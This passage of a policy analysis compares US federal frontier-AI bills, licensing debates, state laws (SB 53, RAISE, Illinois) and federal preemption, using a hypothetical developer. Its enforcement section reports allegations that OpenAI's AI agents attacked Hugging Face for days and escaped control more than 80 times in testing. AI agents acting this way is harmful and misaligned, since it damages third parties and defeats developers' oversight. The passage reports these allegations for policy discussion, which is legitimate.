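The Senate draft deals directly with biological threats, so it is meant to stop models like this one. Releasing the model unchanged would probably breach the duty of care. The government could block the release, and Larkspur could sue. But if Larkspur ran its own tests, officials might not learn the result before 22 June.

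Under the Risk Evaluation Act, the Energy Department could repeat the trial in secret, confirm the danger and advise Larkspur to keep the weights private. Larkspur could still publish them on 22 June without penalty under the bill, as long as it had taken part and supplied what the secretary requested. The government would learn more under this bill than under the other proposals, but the bill would give it no power to use that information.

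| | FRONTIER Act emergency order | SAFE AI Act | Senate draft | Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of commerce | Regulator in the Commerce Department | Government, with details under negotiation | Secretary of energy runs the tests, but nobody rules on release |
| Evidence | Verifiers' referrals and a written finding | Evaluators inside the companies | Safety tests, with a dispute over who runs them | Classified tests and the developer's materials |
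| Standard | Imminent catastrophic risk | Serious and immediate danger | Model judged unsafe | Whether the developer takes part |
| Timing | 45 days, then 90, renewable | Emergency action | Before release | Before release, with no deadline for the tests |
| Appeal | Hearing, then federal courts | Due process promised | Federal court | None set out |
| Penalty | Up to $10 million per violation per day | Civil penalties | No published terms | At least $1 million per day |

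Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act differs from all four because it would bar Larkspur from releasing the model until the government approved it. Officials would not have to prove an emergency or rush to act before the release date. Hashim and colleagues call this a "full-on licensing regime".

### Whether developers should need approval

Support for licensing has risen and fallen. OpenAI advocated it for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS. By June 2026, Trump had expressly rejected mandatory licensing in Executive Order 14409. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) interprets the order as a preference for working with companies voluntarily. Six months later, a senator had introduced a licensing bill.

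Supporters of licensing argue mainly that some harm is irreversible. A company can withdraw a faulty chatbot, but nobody can recall published model weights or a pathogen that has begun to spread. In their view, the public has an interest in preventing such harm because compensation afterwards would be a poor substitute. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy paper that circulated in November, compares AI with nuclear materials, dangerous pathogens and weapons, for which the government sets safeguards in advance. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, asked for binding government standards and more examination of models before companies deploy them, even internally.

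The history of drug approval supports this argument but also shows its drawback. Under a 1938 law, a new drug could go on sale in the United States automatically if the Food and Drug Administration did not object in time. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the agency, kept thalidomide off the market in the early 1960s by repeatedly asking its American distributor for more evidence. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. Congress ended automatic approval in 1962. The number of new drugs introduced each year then fell by more than half, though economists dispute how much of the decline the change caused.

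Delaying a useful model can also lead to deaths, for instance if hospitals would have used it to find a treatment or repair a security flaw. A deadline for the reviewers would limit the delay but bring back the weakness of the 1938 law. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) finds this weakness in a proposal for compulsory CAISI testing that would let a developer release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. CAISI could not block the release even if it finished on time. The institute concludes that the requirement would only be as strong as CAISI's staffing and tools. A better rule would let the reviewers extend the deadline once, for a written reason that the developer could challenge.

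Another objection is that the tests are too weak a basis for deciding which products reach the market. CAISI's own results show how much a score can depend on the prompt or the number of attempts. Some kinds of approval could still be useful with weak tests. Suppose the government reviews 40 models a year, one of which is truly dangerous, and its tests catch a dangerous model 80 per cent of the time but wrongly flag 5 per cent of safe ones. It would wrongly hold up about two safe models a year (0.05 × 39). If each of these delays cost $200 million, they would cost about $390 million a year in total.

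If releasing the dangerous model had a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, the tests would prevent an expected loss of $8 billion (0.8 × 0.01 × $1 trillion). That benefit would exceed the cost of the tests' mistakes as long as the chance of harm was above about 1 in 2,000. This calculation leaves out the cost of reviewing the safe models, and nobody knows the true probabilities. But it shows that imperfect tests can be worthwhile when the possible harm is very large. They would be hard to justify for ordinary faults, such as a chatbot giving bad travel advice.

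Licensing can also protect large firms from competition, because they can afford lawyers and withstand long delays. A bill on extreme AI risks, introduced in the U.S. Congress before 2025, stated that new requirements should not bar new entrants. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring approval only for the most dangerous models and by paying for the tests itself. The small number of frontier laboratories, about five by the Institute for Security and Technology's count, makes this easier. The institute suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones.

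Regulators can also depend on the companies they regulate. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and its officials did not fully understand the flight-control software that contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. For the Senate negotiators, this means that a government with the power to refuse a licence still needs its own staff to do the tests.

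Free speech is a harder legal question. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raised the "Free Expression implications" of the June draft by Obernolte and Trahan, even though that draft did not require licences. American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require people to get permission before they speak. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that requiring a licence to export encryption source code violated the First Amendment, though it later withdrew the opinion. A developer could argue that a model's weights and answers deserve similar protection.

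The government's best reply is that it would judge what a model enables people to do, such as make a weapon, and not the opinions it expresses. It could also copy the safeguards from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case in which the Supreme Court required the censor to prove its case and a court to rule promptly. The hearing and burden of proof in the FRONTIER Act's July text are fairly close to these safeguards. A system that made the developer prove its model safe, with no time limit, would be easier to challenge in court.

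Opponents also fear that requiring approval would help China. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) noted that the White House was warning about this when the two senators introduced their bill. The concern is reasonable because CAISI put the best Chinese open-weight model only about six months behind in mid-2026. A 30-day review would use up at most a sixth of that lead, and probably less, because American engineers could keep working on the next model during the review. A year-long review could use up all of it. Requiring approval could also slow China down if it stopped an American company from publishing weights that Chinese laboratories would copy, but it would do nothing about a dangerous model that a Chinese company had already published.

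The case for requiring approval is therefore strongest for open-weight models with weapons-related abilities. For a model that runs only on its developer's servers, testing combined with a fast emergency order would prevent much of the same harm with less burden. The November policy paper proposes that federal agencies set hazard levels for AI, as they do for nuclear sites and biological laboratories, and require stronger safeguards at each higher level. Congress could then require approval only at the highest level, though this would depend on tests good enough to put a model in the right level.

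### Congress after the midterms

Democrats won the November midterms and are due to take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. Thune will then no longer set the Senate's schedule, and Cruz will no longer chair the Commerce Committee, where the Risk Evaluation Act has been since September 2025. Democrats will be able to choose which bills get hearings and votes, but they cannot pass a law alone. Most bills need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to end debate, and overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of both chambers. The Republicans who sponsor these bills, such as Hawley, Maloy and Obernolte, will therefore still matter.

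Senators can skip debate on a bill by unanimous consent, but a single objection then stops the bill, as happened to an AI bill on 29 September 2026. In mid-September, Representatives Trahan and Beyer led a bipartisan appeal for House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

Members also disagree about whether to create a select committee on AI, a temporary committee for one subject. It could combine work now divided among the committees on commerce, science, homeland security and defence. But existing committees seldom give up bills, and a select committee may have no power to send a bill to a vote. The House gave that power to a select committee on homeland security in 2002, and Congress created the Department of Homeland Security within months. The select committee on the climate crisis, which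 House Democrats set up in 2019, could only investigate and recommend. A committee with only those powers might delay AI legislation by giving leaders a reason to wait for its report.

The sponsors will have to reintroduce all these bills in the new Congress. They will lose little formal progress, because the bills are still at an early stage, and they can use the reintroduction to fix the texts. Hawley and Blumenthal could make their testing programme a real check on release by adding one sentence that lets the secretary of energy block a model that fails.

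## Federal rules and state AI laws

Congress must decide whether a federal AI law would override, or preempt, state laws on the same subject. Disagreement over preemption has held up federal bills since 2025, because states have imposed binding duties on developers and Congress has not. Preemption may remove the only such duties in force, but without it California may in effect set the rules for the whole country.

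### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls SB 53 the first frontier AI safety legislation in the nation. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Each of these developers must publish a short report with every new model, giving such details as its intended uses and any restrictions. A developer whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year must also:

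- publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year;
- summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk in each model's report, and state how far outsiders took part;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, by default every three months.

Much of this wording reappears in the FRONTIER Act. SB 53 neither sets a level of safety that a model must reach nor requires an outside audit. A developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but that approach could be to use them seldom.

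The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, that maximum is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. A developer with $400 million in revenue must also publish its reports, but the statute sets no civil penalty for failing to do so.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it. She objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, replaced much of the bill with text from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE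 Act)* (2026). The legislature's original version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version has no such ban and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The final text from the New York State Senate uses California's compute and revenue thresholds and imposes nearly the same publication duties. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. A large developer may not develop, release or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a statement with this office naming its major owners and its contacts. It must renew the statement at least every two years. A developer that fails to file owes $1,000 a day. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first breach of the main duties and up to $3 million for each later one.

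Large developers will pay the New York office's running costs in proportionate shares. The FRONTIER Act has no comparable source of funding. The New York office can also write rules, including new reporting requirements. This power is probably the most important difference from California, where the legislature would usually have to amend the statute to add a duty.

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law in mid-2026. Akerman, a law firm, points out that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. The Illinois law, SB 315, requires independent auditors to check this every year.

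### The first enforcement cases

In February 2026, a watchdog group made the first prominent accusation under SB 53, claiming that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". Accusations like this are hard to prove if the framework is vague.

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, said Governor Newsom should have chosen the earlier bill.

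California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, still announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company in November. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation as well as endangering the public.

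The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

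The complaint's first page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Both are much older than frontier AI and apply to every kind of business. A federal law that overrode only AI-specific state laws would probably not affect such suits, but one that barred states from regulating AI development by any means could end them.

### Floor and ceiling

The Constitution lets Congress override state law on subjects within federal power. Federal law can set a "floor," a minimum that leaves stricter state rules in place, or a "ceiling," which stops states from requiring more than federal law does.

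Suppose Congress requires an outside audit every two years, while Illinois requires one every year. Larkspur, the hypothetical developer, operates in Illinois and pays $5 million per audit. Its duty over six years would depend on what Congress wrote:

| Federal law | Larkspur's duty | Audits in six years | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor, and one audit can satisfy both laws | An audit every year | 6 | $30 million |
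| Floor, but each law needs its own audit | A state audit every year and a federal audit every second year | 9 | $45 million |
| Ceiling | A federal audit every second year | 3 | $15 million |

The ceiling would save Larkspur at least $15 million, but it would also let problems go unnoticed for longer. If Larkspur stopped following its framework a month after an audit, the next auditor would arrive 23 months later instead of 11. The choice between floor and ceiling matters only where a state is stricter than the federal government. If Congress required yearly audits and Illinois required them every two years, Larkspur would need a yearly audit under either kind of law.

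Congress can also pass a law that doesn't mention state law. Courts then set aside a state rule if a company cannot obey both laws, or if the state rule obstructs the purpose of the federal one. Larkspur could easily obey both audit rules, so the federal rule would probably work much like a floor.

California's SB 53 already overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

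### From the moratorium to the December 2025 order

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without imposing any federal safety duties in exchange. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described bills in California, New York and Michigan as the most significant state bills on frontier AI at the time. California enacted its bill within three months of the Senate vote.

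Supporters of preemption then tried to add it to the annual defence bill. In November, 36 attorneys general from both parties objected in a letter to Congress (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). They argued that states must be able to use existing laws and write new ones, especially to protect children. Congress passed the defence bill without the provision.

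On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. He complained of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", according to the text attributed to the Federal Register, and gave these instructions:

- The attorney general had 30 days to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The commerce secretary had 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws, and to make states with such laws ineligible for some remaining broadband grants as far as federal law allows.
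- Other agencies had to consider giving discretionary grants only to states that have no such laws or agree not to enforce them while they receive the money.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission had to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.
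- Two White House advisers had to draft a law for Congress that would preempt conflicting state AI laws.

Trump told the advisers not to propose overriding state laws on child safety, most rules on data centres, or rules on states' own purchase and use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the proposed legislation, so the order does not expressly stop the task force from suing over a child safety law.

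### Why an order cannot displace state law

The Constitution, federal statutes and treaties override conflicting state law. An executive order does so only if it carries out a power that one of them gives the president. For example, President George W. Bush issued a memorandum directing state courts to comply with an international court's ruling that the United States must review the murder convictions of certain Mexican citizens. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the memorandum could not override Texas's rules on appeals, because neither Congress nor a treaty had given him that power.

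No statute lets the president cancel state AI laws, so Trump's order relies on courts, grants and agencies, all of which have weaknesses as routes. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, although most of the farms affected were in other states. That ruling weakens one argument the task force could make, that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate business in other states. Agencies can attach to grants only the conditions that Congress permits. The FCC regulates communications networks, and its power over AI models is doubtful. Bonta had opposed an earlier FCC inquiry into preempting state AI laws, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*.

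Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025), writing for the law firm Latham & Watkins, expected the order to face legal hurdles and called its full impact uncertain. In August 2026, KPMG (2026) still described challenges to state laws under the order as a possibility.

Elon Musk's company xAI brought the best-known lawsuits against state AI laws. In December 2025 it sued to block AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued. In April xAI sued Colorado over its law on AI and discrimination, again on constitutional grounds, according to Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta*. The Justice Department joined the Colorado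 case on xAI's side.

Neither suit concerns SB 53 or the RAISE Act. A trade secrets argument would be weaker against those two laws, because both let developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. A developer could still argue that forcing it to publish a safety framework violates its freedom of speech.

### What Congress has considered since

In March 2026 the White House published the legislative recommendation that Trump had ordered. Under the proposal, Congress would stop states from regulating AI development and from penalising developers for what other people do with their models. States would keep their general laws, such as those against fraud, and their power to decide where data centres go. The White House did not propose audits or safety frameworks to replace those that states require.

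The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan offered more in return for displacing state laws. For three years it would have displaced those "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not those on how people use one. A document from Trahan's office, described by Roll Call, said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The main duties in those laws would have moved into federal law, and state attorneys general could have enforced them. The draft would also have displaced AB 2013 and part of a California law on watermarking AI-made content, but without a promise to move their duties into federal law.

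Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the current minimum requirements into a federal maximum. The criticism is fair, even though the draft was stricter than SB 53 on audits. Under the draft, states could not have passed a law on AI development to deal with a new danger that appeared in 2028, and Congress might have taken years to act.

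The narrower preemption in the FRONTIER Act's July text would protect state laws on subjects such as discrimination, but not the core of SB 53, which covers the same catastrophic risks as the federal bill. The Senate negotiators' September draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan. It is unclear how many laws it would override.

Federal proposals changed direction on 19 November, about two weeks after Democrats won the midterms. Trahan's revisions to the FRONTIER Act and the outline of the SAFE AI Act would leave stricter state laws in force. So would Schiff's MONITOR Act, according to Hashim and colleagues. Under these proposals, Illinois could keep its yearly audits whatever interval Congress chose. But the sponsors now have less to offer companies and Republicans whose main reason to support a federal law was to override state laws, and they will probably still need some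 of those Republicans to pass a bill in the Senate.

### The case for one national rule

A frontier model is usually the same product in every state, and its developer makes most safety decisions once. If California requires a test before release, people in Ohio also get the tested model, although they can't vote for California's legislators. The most serious risks also concern national security. A state emergency office cannot run the NSA's classified tests and has no intelligence service to track foreign hackers.

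Complying with separate state laws also takes companies time. In *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation*, John Dearie, head of the Center for American Entrepreneurship, warns of "complexity, uncertainty, and confusion" if states act without coordination. Meta and Amazon, which would both benefit from fewer state rules, are on the center's corporate advisory council. Still, the concern is reasonable for a small company that sells AI products in many states. According to the National Conference of State Legislatures, 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures in 2025.

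This objection is much weaker against the frontier laws. Their main duties start at $500 million in revenue, so a start-up that builds on someone else's model would rarely have to do anything under them.

### The case for keeping state laws

A ceiling would be safest if federal duties were at least as strong as the state duties they replaced. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The 2025 moratorium failed that test completely. Even a good federal law could fail it in practice if Congress did not fund the regulator, because states could no longer step in.

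States can also try out rules before Congress adopts them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in bad policies if they act too early but leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this problem by making companies disclose evidence that later laws can use. The Hugging Face incident has already provided some evidence by exposing the gap in SB 53's reporting rule.

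Mandated transparency also has support on the right. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, calls it "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Newsom signed SB 53 as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

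These state experiments can show whether a rule is workable and what it costs, but they are less able to show how much harm it prevents. If one state requires an audit and another does not, researchers cannot compare safer and less safe models in the two states, because the same developers sell the same models in both.

### How far the laws conflict and what they cost

The three frontier laws conflict very little. They share a scope, definitions and core duties. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* concludes that together they form "a coherent compliance regime". KPMG suggests they could become a de facto national standard. CSIS sees an emerging consensus on safety frameworks that extends to bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

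A developer could write one framework for all three states, follow the shortest deadline for reporting incidents, file New York's ownership statement and hire the auditor Illinois requires. None of these steps would conflict with another state's law. The patchwork argument is stronger for AI laws on other subjects, where states have copied one another less.

There are no good figures yet on the cost of the frontier laws, partly because New York's is not in force. For a rough idea, the Commerce Department estimated in 2024 that its own reporting rule would take about 5,000 hours a year across all companies. At $200 an hour, that is $1 million a year, or $3 million if three states required entirely separate reports. Each large developer earns more than $500 million a year, so the paperwork would be a minor expense even if the estimate were ten times too low. Audits would cost more, but only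 Illinois requires them.

Opponents of state AI laws often cite much larger cost estimates for privacy laws. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funding from technology companies, estimated that 50 different state privacy laws could cost businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years. Those laws would apply to a huge number of ordinary businesses, whereas the frontier AI laws apply to a handful of developers, so the estimate is of almost no use in judging the cost of SB 53.

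Congress could remove most of the duplication without limiting how strict state rules can be. California and New York already allow their officials to accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as their own. A federal law setting minimum standards could do the same for safety frameworks and audits. Larkspur would then pay for six audits instead of nine, and Illinois would still get an audit every year.
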